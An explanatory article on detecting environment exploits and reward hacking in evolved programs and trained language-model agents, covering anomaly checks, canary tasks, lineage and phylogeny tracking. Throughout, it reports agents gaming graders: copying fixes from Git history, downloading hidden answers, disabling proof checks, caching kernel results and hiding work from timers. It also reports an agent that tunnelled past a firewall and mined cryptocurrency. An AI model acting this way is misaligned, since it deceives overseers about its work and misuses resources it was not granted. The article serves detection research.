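# How designers find out that agents are exploiting their environment: lineage tracking, knockout analysis and trajectory monitoring

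## What an environment exploit is and why the score does not reveal it

An environment exploit is a way for an evolving program or a trained AI agent to raise its score through a flaw in its environment, or in the scoring, without doing the task its designers intended. Researchers in artificial life, who breed computer programs to study evolution, have found such exploits since the 1990s. Companies that train language models by trial and error now find them too, and usually call them reward hacking.

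*AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases where the reward favors the wrong behavior from cases where the reward is reasonable but a glitch in the environment lets the agent skip the challenge. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) recounts how Karl Sims met both when he evolved simulated creatures in the early 1990s. When he rewarded average speed over the ground, the creatures grew tall and stiff and gained speed by falling over. When he wanted swimmers, some creatures twitched small body parts so quickly that errors in the simulated physics accumulated and pushed them through the water. To stop the falling, he had to change the point at which scoring began, and to stop the twitching, he had to repair the simulator. The distinction is not sharp, because the reward and the environment together define the task, so a designer looking for exploits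 usually has to check both.

An agent's *environment* determines what the agent can do and what happens when it does it. For a language model, according to Barber and Denain's industry survey for the research group Epoch AI, the environment consists of the available actions and the files, settings and application state that determine what those actions do. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing the next action, and the *reward* is the number it gets for an attempt. The corresponding quantity in evolution is *fitness*, which is either a formula the researcher writes (such as distance walked before falling) or, where organisms compete freely, how fast an individual reproduces. A *trajectory*, or rollout, is the ordered record of what an agent observed, wrote and did in one attempt.

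### Digital organisms in Avida

Much of the older experience with exploits comes from Avida, a software platform that Chris Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown began to develop in 1993. It runs digital organisms, which are self-copying programs that mutate and compete. Ofria and Wilke describe how the platform works in detail in *Avida*. An organism's genome is a sequence of instructions, drawn in most experiments from a set of 26, and a virtual processor with three registers and two stacks executes them in order. To reproduce, the organism allocates memory, copies its genome into it one instruction at a time, and splits. The copy instruction deliberately makes errors. With a probability that the experimenter sets, it writes a random instruction in place of the right one, which produces most of the variation. Space is limited, so a newborn typically overwrites another organism.

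An organism can also read numbers from its environment, work on them, and write a number out. If the output is the correct answer to one of nine logic operations on the inputs, Avida speeds up the processors of both parent and offspring from the next division on. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used speed-ups ranging from a factor of 2 for the easiest operations to a factor of 32 for EQU ("equals"), which compares two strings of bits and writes a 1 wherever they agree, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. The speed-ups for different operations multiply, but each operation is rewarded only once in an organism's lifetime, and only if all 32 bits of the output are correct.

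Fitness is the product of these rewards and the organism's replication efficiency, which is its genome length divided by the number of instructions it executes in a life cycle. So an organism that gains the EQU reward but doubles the length of its life cycle still reproduces 16 times as fast as before. Selection strongly favors correct outputs but not any particular way of producing them, because Avida checks only whether the output is right. Ofria and Wilke count this as a strength, since the organisms find methods that no programmer would have thought of, but it also makes exploits possible.

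### Language-model agents in training

A language-model agent works in a loop, described in *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026). The model receives a task and a list of tools and writes a response. If the response contains a tool call, such as opening a file or running a command, the surrounding software executes it and adds the output to the history. The model then reads the longer history and responds again. The attempt ends when a response contains no tool call. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the textbook term "policy" for the model.

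*Belayer* (2026) lists three steps that training repeats: rollout, rewarding and model training. The model generates a batch of trajectories, a grader scores each one, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters based on the scores. In coding tasks, the grader is often a set of hidden tests that fail on the original software and pass once the bug is fixed.

To adjust the model, the software converts rewards into *advantages*, numbers that determine how far each trajectory counts for or against the behaviour in it. A common rule takes a group of attempts at the same task, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if every attempt earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Suppose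 a model makes eight attempts at fixing a hard bug. Seven are honest but fail, and score 0. In the eighth, the model copies the fix from a file that somebody forgot to delete, and scores 1. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the copying gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each honest failure about −0.38. Training on this group therefore reinforces only the copying. On tasks where honest work nearly always fails, an exploit may be the only thing training can reinforce, and Gui notes that training reinforces it just as it would a real solution.

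*Maco-RL* (2026) reports a similar case from its early experiments. Models earned reward by taking finished fixes from a project's Git history (the record of every change to the code) or by copying a missing function from a leftover build directory. The developers found the behaviour in training and in evaluation trajectories, and removed the history and the leftover copies.

### Sixteen bits

In a simpler case, the original version of Avida gave organisms inputs only 16 bits long. The designers wanted them to compute the answers, but according to Ofria and Wilke, the organisms quickly began guessing at random, which often took less time than performing the computation. The designers then lengthened the inputs to 32 bits.

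Some arithmetic shows why the length matters. This is an illustration, not a model of what the organisms did. Suppose a guesser writes each bit at random, with 0 and 1 equally likely. The chance of matching one particular answer of *n* bits is then 1 in 2ⁿ:

- 16 bits: 1 in 65,536
- 32 bits: 1 in 4,294,967,296, or about 1 in 4.3 billion

A population gets many tries at a one-in-65,536 chance. Ofria and Wilke mention populations of 10,000 organisms running through 20,000 generations a day on a desktop computer. If every organism made one such guess per generation, some organism would hit a given 16-bit answer about every seven generations, or some 3,000 times a day. A hit on a 32-bit answer would take around 430,000 generations, or three weeks of computing.

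This calculation doesn't explain how guessing could be faster than performing the task, though. A single organism guessing blindly would need tens of thousands of tries on average, whereas Lenski and colleagues wrote a program by hand that performs EQU in 19 instructions. The organisms' guesses were presumably more accurate than uniform ones, but Ofria and Wilke do not describe them.

The case does show clearly why nobody could have detected the problem from the score. A lucky guess and a computed answer are the same string of bits. They earn the same reward and the same faster processor, and the statistics count each as one more organism that performs the operation. They differ in how the organism arrived at the output and in whether it would get the next one right. Ofria and Wilke concede that the organisms had found the most efficient solution to the problem they faced, which was not the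 problem the designers thought they had set. They add that although this error was easy to find, other cheating will not be.

### Odd scores that are not exploits

A surprising success may be sound, and Lehman and colleagues collected several examples. In one experiment, digital organisms had to follow a trail of nutrients, with a penalty for stepping off it and no way to sense where it ended. The researchers expected even the best organism to overshoot by a step. When one scored perfectly, they inspected it and found that it had evolved a step counter. In another experiment, Babak Hodjat's system produced solutions to a signal-routing problem that seemed to have too few rules to be correct. The team suspected an exploit, but when they ran the solution on every possible input, it passed them all. It needed fewer rules because it used the order in which the software evaluates them.

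Lehman and colleagues class both as legitimate. That seems right for the routing problem, since the solution worked on every case that existed. The step counter is more debatable, because a designer who wanted organisms that could follow a trail of any length could reasonably object to it. Whether a solution is legitimate depends on what the designer wanted, not on the behaviour alone. NIST, the US standards agency, takes a similar view of AI evaluations. It holds that a measurement's validity depends on whether the model violated the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether it broke an explicit rule or could have known better.

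A high score can also be misleading when the agent has done nothing wrong. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a training system for coding agents, reports that in 2.5% of cases the grader itself applied the reference fix before running the tests. A model may also reproduce a fix that it saw in its training data. Gui reasonably counts this as honest work, because the knowledge was in the model before the run began, but the score still overstates what the model can do on a new problem.

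Low scores are just as ambiguous. Often the agent failed, but sometimes a broken test rejected good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems from a well-known set of 500 software-repair tasks. At least 59.4% of the 138 had material flaws in the tests or the problem description. OpenAI picked these problems because its o3 model did not solve them consistently, so the percentage does not carry over to the other 362. In one flawed problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name, so a valid repair that uses any other name crashes on import. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using judge models when a whole group of attempts fails, to determine whether the task was really hard, the instructions were incomplete, the environment was broken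 or the grading was at fault.

In training, a false score of zero does more harm than a lost data point. *Avalon-M1* (2026) points out that software can retry or drop a crashed session, but a false zero enters training as a real outcome. False zeros also tend to occur with particular behaviours, so they bias what the model learns rather than just adding noise.

### Exposure, attempt, use and reward obtained

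An environment can contain an exploit that a given agent never uses. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which agents had to match telecom records that belong together. The hidden answers were in a public repository that the agent could reach over its network connection. In one run the agent built a matching program from the supplied records, and in another it downloaded the answers and converted them to the required format. Both runs received the same reward.

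The *exposure* was identical in the two runs because it is a property of the environment, meaning that an exploit is available. *Use* means that the agent took the exploit in a particular run. An *attempt* falls between the two, when an agent looks for an exploit, whether or not it finds one. Whether the exploit produced the score, the *reward obtained*, is a separate question.

An agent can try to exploit its environment without seeing the answer or gaining any reward. Gui built an environment with no later history in the repository, no network connection, and no permission to change files, so there was no answer to find. The tasks were 20 difficult changes to large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. Nearly every model tested still went looking, first through the repository's history, then through Git's raw storage, then across the whole disk. A designer can learn something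 about the models' habits from these searches, but nothing about inflated scores.

Zheng and colleagues also report a run on a theorem-proving task in which the agent first tampered with a build cache. It abandoned that attempt, and the edit never reached the submission. It then disabled a crucial check inside the file it submitted and received full reward for an invalid proof. The cache edit had no effect on the score, so anyone who found only that edit would have missed the exploit that earned the reward.

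Published rates mix these levels and use different definitions. *Incident-Arena* (2026) separates the levels by having a judge model give each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A run counts as an attempt from 0.3, as an exploit from 0.85, and as a successful exploit only if it also earned the reward. Zheng and colleagues give the same verdict, "agent violation", to runs that attempted a forbidden path and runs that used one. *LEGO-RL* lists reading the Git history as a shortcut, with an incidence of 4.6 to 20.5% before the developers closed it off, while Gui treats a routine look through the full history as ordinary engineering. Comparing such figures requires checking what each one counts.

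### What a diagnosis has to establish

A designer who suspects an exploit first needs a record of the run to establish whether it happened. The designer can start with the transcript, the readable part of a trajectory, but it is incomplete. What happens in a run depends on the state of the agent's files and processes as well as on the logged text, and the transcript may not show what the grader received. Zheng and colleagues measured 96% accuracy with evidence from the surrounding infrastructure, for the runs on which their system reached a verdict, compared with 36% from transcripts alone.

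When an organism gets its answers suspiciously fast, designers still have to find out how. They do this by examining, step by step, the instructions an organism executes, or the commands an agent runs and the files it accesses. Ofria and Wilke advise experimenters to always step through some of the population and try to understand how the organisms work, even when nothing looks wrong.

Finding out when an exploit began requires records saved before anyone suspected it. In Avida, this record is the lineage, the chain of parents and offspring from the first ancestor to one individual. Lenski and colleagues followed one lineage through 344 genetic changes and found that EQU first appeared at the 111th. For a model in training, the equivalent is a set of trajectories or saved versions of the model from successive points in the run. The date matters because results from before the exploit began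 may still be valid.

A record alone cannot show whether the score depends on the exploit. Lenski and colleagues faced the same problem with EQU, a legitimate function. The change just before EQU appeared had cut the organism's fitness by more than half. The lineage showed the order of events, but not whether this harmful change was incidental or had made EQU possible. So they reversed that one change in the first organism that performed EQU, and EQU disappeared.

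The same reasoning applies to a flaw in the environment. Designers can fix it, run the agent again and see how much of the score remains. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, a defensible report of reward hacking must state whether the behaviour persists after the repair. Longer inputs in Avida could serve as both a repair and a test, because organisms that compute their answers would keep their reward while those that guess would lose it. Some of the score lost after a repair may still have been earned, since *Avalon-M1* records that hardening an environment sometimes blocked honest builds.

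## Anomalies in scores and resource use

An anomaly is a departure from a stated expectation. Lehman and colleagues define surprise in nearly the same way, as an outcome that differs significantly from what the experimenter expected, and note that it is subjective. Stating the expectation beforehand makes surprise less subjective, because anyone can then check a result against the expectation. Designers can base the expectation on earlier runs, on a physical or logical limit that no agent should be able to beat, on a second measure of the same goal, or on the computing time and network traffic the task should need.

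### Earlier runs

A designer can compare a new score with those from earlier runs that somebody has inspected, and examine the run if its score exceeds their usual range by more than a chosen margin. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) uses a standard rule for outliers. The rule takes the values a quarter and three quarters of the way up the sorted scores, and flags any score that exceeds the upper value by more than three times the difference between the two. If the middle half of the earlier scores lay between 40 and 50, the rule would flag anything above 80.

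The experimenters in Lehman and colleagues' collection mostly relied on judgment instead. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved control software for the brakes that stop an aircraft as it lands on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the software sets the pressure on two drums attached to that cable. Feldt expected to wait many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the physics simulator. Some of the programs produced a force too large for the computer to store, and the stored value rolled over to zero. The simulator then registered no stress on the aircraft or the pilot, which resulted in a perfect score. Feldt found the exploit because the high scores came so early, and he might have accepted the same scores as success if they had appeared after thousands of generations.

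Peter Krcah bred virtual creatures to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height of their center of gravity, and got creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm. He also got a few tall towers that scored well by standing still, so he changed the measure to the greatest distance between the ground and the block that started lowest. Some of the next creatures were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times as high. Krcah could tell from the scores that something had changed, but he had to watch the creatures to find out what. These creatures had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. They kicked their foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air without any jump.

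GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, produced a different kind of anomaly. In one experiment, it scored each program by how closely its output matched the correct output, which the experimenters had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly received perfect scores, although all of them were still broken. One program had deleted the text files, and the scoring code gave every program full marks when the files were missing. Most of the programs with perfect scores had therefore done nothing unusual. Examining one of them at random would have shown that it didn't work, but probably not why it scored so well. To find out why, the designer has to find the program that ran just before the scores jumped.

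### Physical and logical limits

A limit on what is possible is a more reliable basis for spotting anomalies than a record of past runs, because it also applies to methods that nobody has tried yet. Some limits are logical. For example, a sorted list must have as many entries as the original. GenProg once "repaired" a sorting program by making it always return an empty list, which passed because the tests checked only whether the output was in order. Counting the entries in the output would have exposed the problem.

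Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that had to learn, within one lifetime, which objects were food and which were poison, and they reshuffled the answer every generation. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. A network cannot recognize poison that it does not perceive, so the information had to be coming from somewhere else. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, and the networks reversed their last response each time. This strategy stopped working once the order was random.

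Hardware limits matter most for agents that write GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out one part of a computation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor. These agents earn their score through speed, and no kernel can run faster than the processor allows. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, a set of kernel problems from the chip company NVIDIA, calculate the shortest possible running time in three steps:

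1. Count the arithmetic operations in the reference program, and the bytes that have to travel to and from memory.
2. Divide the operations by the processor's peak arithmetic speed, and the bytes by its memory bandwidth.
3. Take the larger of the two times, since calculation and data transfer can overlap but neither can be skipped.

As a formula, the bound is

T = max(operations ÷ peak speed, bytes ÷ bandwidth).

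One example is a kernel from a language model called Jamba. It has to move about 126 megabytes and performs 427 operations per byte, or roughly 54 billion in all. At 8 terabytes per second, the data transfer takes about 0.016 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes longer and sets the lower bound on the kernel's runtime at 0.06 milliseconds. If an agent's kernel reportedly finishes in 0.02 milliseconds, either it skipped some of the work, the timer missed some of it, or the bound is wrong.

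Lin and colleagues treat a time below the bound as a reason to audit both the kernel and the bound. Their tool uses the shapes of the data but not the values, so a kernel that takes advantage of repeated values could legitimately beat the bound. Less precise arithmetic also runs faster. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) therefore calculate the bound for 16-bit arithmetic, even though the problems specify 32-bit numbers, and flag a kernel only if its time is more than 10% below that bound.

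Some exploits do produce implausibly large speedups. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes early runs in which the reported speedup sometimes exceeded 1,000 times, because the kernel could compute its answer once and return the saved copy in every later round. In *HPCAgent-Bench*, Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues (2026) deliberately weakened their safeguards and saw an agent reach 5,309 times the original speed in the same way. Its program saved the result and recognized the input by its memory address and a few sampled values. When they supplied new inputs, the speedup fell to 20 times, so the anomalous score reflected some real optimization as well as the exploit.

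Most exploits in Hari and colleagues' experiments never came near the bound, though. The check rarely flagged a kernel, and a language model that reviewed the code found far more exploits. In one setup with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the average speedup fell from 5.34 times to 2.85 times when the filters removed suspect kernels. Nearly half of the apparent speedup was false, and most of the false part came from kernels whose reported speeds were possible on the hardware.

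### Canary tasks

A designer can also set up an artificial limit with a canary, a task built so that an agent's handling of it reveals an exploit. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a version, from work by Wahi, in which the answer key is deliberately wrong. Suppose the task is to calculate 17 × 23, and the key lists 381 instead of 391. An agent that does the multiplication fails, while one that copies the key passes. The designer mixes such tasks with ordinary ones, leaves them out of the accuracy figure, and decides in advance what to do if an agent passes one.

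Passing a canary suggests that an agent is exploiting its environment but doesn't prove it, because coincidence, an ambiguous question or an unrelated bug in the grader can also produce a pass. A record with no passes is even weaker evidence that the agent isn't cheating, since it may use its exploit only on some tasks, none of them canaries.

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the research group EleutherAI, uses the word "canaries" a little differently, to mean problems in an evaluation set that are very easy to exploit. One of the project's aims was to find out how well they work. The hope is presumably that a model will take the easy exploits first and so give early warning. A later EleutherAI experiment offers some support. The researchers fine-tuned a model on examples of exploits and measured how often it exploited unfamiliar kinds of problems at successive checkpoints. At the first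 checkpoint they found two exploits in about 10,000 attempts. Four kinds of exploit did not appear until checkpoint 25 or later, and these were generally more complicated. EleutherAI warns that the pattern isn't clear-cut. The model also learned from worked examples instead of from reward, so it may behave differently in real training.

It makes sense to keep canaries like these in the evaluation set, because an easily exploited task that gave a reward during training would reinforce the behaviour the designer was trying to detect.

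### A second measure of the same goal

Often nobody can calculate a limit, but a designer can measure the same goal in two ways and keep one measure out of training. EleutherAI does this with djinn, a library of coding problems whose graders have known flaws. A secure grader marks the same solutions, and the difference between the two rewards indicates how much of the score may come from exploits.

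In an example with invented numbers, the designer collects 200 solutions from the model at each checkpoint and runs two sets of tests on them. Only the first set determines the reward.

| Training step | Pass the training tests | Also pass the held-out tests | Pass only the training tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| 100 | 62 | 56 | 6 |
| 200 | 84 | 76 | 8 |
| 300 | 104 | 94 | 10 |
| 400 | 136 | 90 | 46 |
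| 500 | 166 | 72 | 94 |

The training score rises throughout and shows no sign of a problem. Up to step 300, about a tenth of the solutions that pass the training tests fail the held-out ones. This gap is normal because training tests miss some honest bugs, and EleutherAI found that such bugs accounted for many of the apparent exploits in its own data. At step 400, the share jumps to a third, or 46 solutions. At the earlier rate, about 14 would have failed, so the designer has 46 solutions to read and about 32 extra failures to explain. By step 500, the model also solves fewer problems than it did at step 300, which honest bugs in a still-improving model would not explain. A fault in the held-out tests might explain it, which is another reason to read the solutions before deciding.

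The second measure only helps if it is independent of the first. In one of Budanaz and colleagues' problems, agents had to write a program that searched a list for a match. They could read the code that generated the practice lists, which always placed the match in the same stretch. Twelve of the final programs searched that stretch first and were correct on every list the visible code could generate. They failed the final grading, which used a hidden generator that put a match earlier in the list.

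Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, systematically studied how two measures diverge. In one of their simulations, a trained agent has to merge a car onto a highway. The designers want short journeys but reward high average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge, but larger ones stopped the car on the ramp so that the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down. This raised average speed, but it also raised average journey time because the car on the ramp never completed its journey.

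The researchers tried nine flawed rewards in four environments. In five cases the true reward fell as the agent became more capable, and in four of those the fall was sudden. The flawed and true rewards usually remained positively correlated even where the agent was exploiting the difference between them, so a designer who checked only for that correlation would have missed most of these cases.

### Polynomaly and what followed

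In practice, the true reward may be unavailable or available only occasionally. Pan and colleagues therefore proposed Polynomaly, a detection task that doesn't require it. The detector receives a trusted policy, which humans have checked and found acceptable though not outstanding, and must decide whether an unknown policy is acceptable or problematic.

Their own detectors run the unknown policy, stop at regular intervals, and calculate the probability that each policy, unknown and trusted, assigns to every possible action in the current situation. They measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities at each stop, then take either the average or the range of these distances over the run. A large result means that the trusted policy would have acted differently.

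Pan and colleagues rated each detector by the probability that it gives a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would achieve 50%. One detector based on average distance reached 88.9% on a highway bottleneck but 45.2% in a simulation of pandemic policy. A detector based on spread reached 88.1% in the pandemic simulation but only 57.1% on one of the merging tasks. Every detector they reported fell below 60% on at least one of the five tasks. Each task included only 10 to 23 policies, so the percentages are imprecise, but the detectors' performance probably does vary between tasks.

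The approach also has a weakness that better statistics would not remove. It measures how much a policy differs from the trusted one, and if the trusted policy is mediocre, a much better policy will differ from it too, even if it does not exploit the environment.

Later work has mostly changed what the detector compares. Shihab and colleagues combined six detectors and tested them on 2,156 expert-labeled episodes. About 78% of the episodes they flagged were real reward hacking, and they caught about 82% of all the reward hacking in the set. However, two of the six compare the reward with the true objective, which Polynomaly does not provide. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) replaces the trusted policy with a plain-language sentence stating the task's purpose. A language model reads that sentence and the agent's written reasoning, then judges whether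 the agent is pursuing that purpose or something else.

EleutherAI has tried to predict exploits before they become common. It started the model off with snippets of exploit-minded reasoning and used the results to estimate how likely the model was to exploit a problem unprompted. The early estimates were far too low, often by a factor of hundreds or more, but their trend separated the six cases in which an exploit later became common from the ten in which it did not. EleutherAI concedes that this was an easy test, because it mainly distinguished a model trained on exploits from models that were not.

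### Resource use

To check resource use, the designer estimates how much processor time, memory, network traffic and hardware the task should need, records what each run uses, and investigates runs that use more or less than expected.

Unusually low resource use can reveal an exploit just as unusually high use can. In another GenProg project, the fitness function limited each program's processor time to prevent runaway computation. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which never reached the limit because a sleeping program performs no computation. A designer who compared processor time with elapsed time would have seen the problem immediately, because processor time stayed near zero while elapsed time kept growing.

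Budanaz and colleagues found a more elaborate use of sleep. Their scoring tool reports only how fast the agent's program ran. One agent wanted to learn two hidden properties of the test data, so it submitted programs that slept for a time calculated from those properties, then tried to work out their values from the reported speed. It gained nothing, because the final grading used different data. Its final answer was about as fast as the original program, so the score showed no sign of the attempt. The benchmark checks the source code of every submission for sleep commands, which is meant to catch this kind of attempt.

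Other agents hid some of their work from the timer. Lin and colleagues describe kernels that moved work to background threads, or to GPU queues that the timer did not cover, so the measured part seemed to finish almost instantly. Their software now counts active threads and forces all outstanding work to finish before it stops the clock.

*Let It Flow* (2025), the report on Alibaba's ROME agent model, says the first sign of trouble came from a firewall, not the training curves. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside intruder, but the violations kept returning at irregular times and in several runs. The team then matched the firewall's timestamps against the training records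 and found that the traffic coincided with specific episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The logs of those episodes showed that the agent had started the actions itself. In one case, it had opened a connection from an Alibaba server to an outside address, which could let someone in past the firewall. It had also used the company's GPUs to mine cryptocurrency.

Matching timestamps helped the team diagnose the cause of the alarm. It ruled out an intruder, at least for the episodes the team examined, and showed the team which logs to read. But the behaviour may have earned no reward, in which case it was not an environment exploit. *Let It Flow* describes the tunnel and the mining as side effects that the tasks neither requested nor required. A lack of reward would also explain why the training curves looked normal.

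### How much an anomaly proves

Legitimate work also produces anomalies, so a designer who discarded every striking speedup would lose the results that make such agents useful. Budanaz and colleagues ran the same model on the same problem 20 times, and the results ranged from about half the original speed to 100 times faster because the model found four different algorithms. On another problem, an agent achieved a legitimate 34.6-fold speedup by splitting a loop into independent chains.

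Sometimes a designer can explain an anomaly completely and still not know whether to call it an exploit. Hari and colleagues describe a problem from KernelBench, a widely used collection of GPU tasks, whose steps cancel out so that the answer is always zero. Agents often discovered this and wrote kernels that just output zeros, which is correct for every possible input. They admit that one could defend this as a valid optimization, but they dropped the problem because it wasn't what they wanted to measure.

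Odd behaviour may also come from an agent that has learned too little. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a set of teaching experiments, gave a simple agent 5 points for ending its run in a pit. The agent headed for the pit, and this was at first mistaken for reward hacking. But the pit would have been the best choice only if it gave about 7.8 points or more, so the agent was failing to maximize even the reward as written. When the pit gave 20 points, the agent also headed for it, and this time it was the best choice. Because the agents behaved the same way in both cases, only a calculation of the best possible policy could show which one was maximizing its reward.

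The rarer exploits are, the larger the share of alarms that are false. If, for illustration, a fifth of the episodes in Shihab and colleagues' study involved reward hacking, their figures would imply that the detectors wrongly flagged about 5.6% of the honest episodes. In a training run where only one episode in a hundred involved hacking, the same detectors would raise about seven false alarms for each correct one.

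A normal score is even weaker evidence of honest work than an anomalous score is of an exploit. An exploit will not noticeably change the average score if it occurs only twice in 10,000 attempts or scores only slightly higher than honest work. *Kevin* (2025) reports a bug in KernelBench's grading software that let a new kernel reuse memory that still held the reference program's correct answer. A kernel that computed only part of the answer would therefore pass. If it did half of the work, it might run twice as fast, a speedup that an honest agent could easily achieve.

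A whole collection of results can be wrong even when no single result looks strange. Sakana AI published thousands of GPU kernels written by its AI CUDA Engineer, with a median speedup of 1.13 times. When *EvoEngineer* (2025) re-evaluated the published kernels, the median was 0.82, which is slower than the original programs, and the number of tasks with a real speedup fell from 63 to 22. Differences in hardware and software may explain some of the drop. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) found that its own average speedup on KernelBench fell from 3.13 to 1.49 once it left out the tasks with known flaws. Speedups of 1.13 and 3.13 are both plausible, so a check for extreme scores would not have flagged either.

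## Recording ancestry: lineages and phylogenies

The record of who descended from whom in an evolving population is another kind of evidence, and it can help even when every score looks normal. Besides the *lineage* of a single individual, a designer can study the *phylogeny*, the tree of descent of a whole population. Biologists have to infer both from DNA and fossils, but the software in a digital system carries out every birth, so it can log each relationship as it happens. A designer who suspects one organism can then look up its ancestors, check which relatives behave the same way, and find out whether the behaviour arose once or several times.

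Ancestry records only help explain behaviour that passes from parent to offspring. The GenProg program that deleted the answer files also raised the scores of programs that did not descend from it, so tracing the ancestry of the high-scoring programs would not have identified it. Training a language model usually produces no branching family tree to study, because each saved version has one predecessor and no siblings.

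### Direct tracking

The most obvious method is to log every birth. *Analysis of Phylogeny Tracking Algorithms for Serial and Multiprocess Applications* (Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Dolson, 2024) describes the procedure. The software creates a record for each founder, then adds a record for each offspring with a link to its parent. Adding an offspring takes the same short time no matter how large or old the population is.

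The log takes up a lot of memory because it keeps a record of every organism that ever lived. Common simulations produce about 200 million births a day. If each record took 100 bytes, the log would grow by 20 gigabytes a day, so designers usually merge some records and delete others.

*Phylotrack* (Dolson, Rodriguez-Papa and Moreno, 2024) describes a software library that records both lineages and phylogenies. It gives each founder an ID number. At each birth, the simulation sends the library the parent's ID and the offspring's genome. The offspring gets the parent's ID if their genomes are identical, and a new ID otherwise. One entry in the tree can therefore represent thousands of identical relatives.

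The designer can also group organisms that behave alike into one entry, even if their genomes differ. This saves more memory but can hide an exploit. If the tree groups organisms by which logic operations they get right, an organism that computes its answers could share an entry with a descendant that guesses them, and the tree would not record the change.

The other saving comes from *pruning*, which means deleting branches that have died out. Each record notes whether its organism is alive and how many of its offspring still have a surviving line. When an organism dies, the software does the following:

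1. It marks the organism as dead.
2. If the organism has no surviving descendants, it deletes the record and lowers the parent's count by one.
3. If the parent is also dead and its count is now zero, it deletes the parent's record too, and continues up the tree until it reaches an ancestor that is alive or has living descendants.

Suppose organism A had two offspring, B and C, and B had one, D. A and B are already dead. When D dies, the software deletes D and then B, which has no other descendants. A's count of offspring in the tree falls from two to one, so A stays as the parent of C.

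After pruning, a typical tree has a long bare stem and a bushy top. The stem runs from the first ancestor to the most recent common ancestor of everyone alive, and the top contains that ancestor's surviving descendants. Memory grows roughly with the number of living organisms plus the number of generations, rather than with their product. In a test of the *Phylotrack* library, Dolson and colleagues measured a peak of 296 mebibytes for 100,000 organisms over about 40 generations, compared with 71 for 1,000 organisms. They expect most experiments to need less, because selection, which their test lacked, kills off branches faster. But each of their genomes was a single number, and longer genomes take up more memory if the designer stores them.

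Pruning causes no error in the ancestry of living organisms, but someone looking for exploits may also want records of extinct lineages. A shortcut that appeared in a few organisms and died out is still evidence that the environment allows it. *Phylotrack* lets users switch pruning off for this kind of purpose. Moreno and colleagues mention that one can also save more memory by cutting off the stem, the lineage leading to the most recent common ancestor, but that would be a poor choice here. If an exploit arose once and the whole population has inherited it, it must have arisen in the most recent common ancestor or one of that organism's own ancestors, so cutting off the stem could delete the record of the organism in which it arose.

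Discarded branches can also contain legitimate solutions. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search in which a language model repeatedly rewrote a program that chose which parts of a model's working memory to keep within a fixed budget. The evaluator never checked that programs stayed within the budget, and the program from iteration 1264 exploited the omission. The developers rejected it and reported a program from iteration 1073 that the search had discarded. That program belonged to a different lineage, which had happened to preserve a section of code that the search should have left alone. The developers concede that they cannot tell from a single run whether the discovery was robust or depended on a lucky lineage.

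### Hereditary stratigraphy

Direct tracking is harder when a simulation runs on many processors. An organism may move to another processor and leave descendants there, so the software cannot safely delete its parent's record until it receives confirmation that they have all died out. Lost data are a worse problem, because the tracker cannot connect a whole branch to the rest of the tree if even one message about a birth goes missing. Moreno and colleagues see no clear way for it to recover.

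*Hereditary stratigraphy* avoids the central log by storing a little of the history in each organism. At every birth, the offspring inherits its parent's list of random numbers and adds a new one. These numbers, or *fingerprints*, have no effect on how the organism behaves. Two organisms have the same fingerprints for the generations in which they shared an ancestor, and different ones afterwards. In this invented example, each fingerprint is a number from 0 to 255:

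| Organism | Gen. 1 | Gen. 2 | Gen. 3 | Gen. 4 | Gen. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 | 204 | 63 | 90 | 8 |
| B | 17 | 204 | 63 | 151 | 22 |
| C | 17 | 58 | 130 | 4 | 77 |

A and B match through generation 3, so their last common ancestor lived in generation 3. C matches them only in generation 1, so its branch split off first. To build the whole tree, the software puts lists that begin the same way on the same path and starts a new branch where a list first differs from those already in the tree.

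Fingerprints can also match by accident. If each has *b* bits, two independent ones match with probability 2⁻ᵇ, which is 1/2 for one bit and 1/256 for eight bits (one byte). Accidental matches always make two organisms look more closely related than they are. The average number of accidental matches in a row after two lineages split is 1/(2ᵇ − 1), or one for single bits and about 0.004 for bytes. Researchers can subtract this average to correct the bias.

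An organism cannot keep every fingerprint for millions of generations, so the software discards some as the list grows. Each deletion makes the dates less precise. If A and B had both lost their fingerprints for generation 3, the designer would know only that they shared an ancestor in generation 2 and had separated by generation 4.

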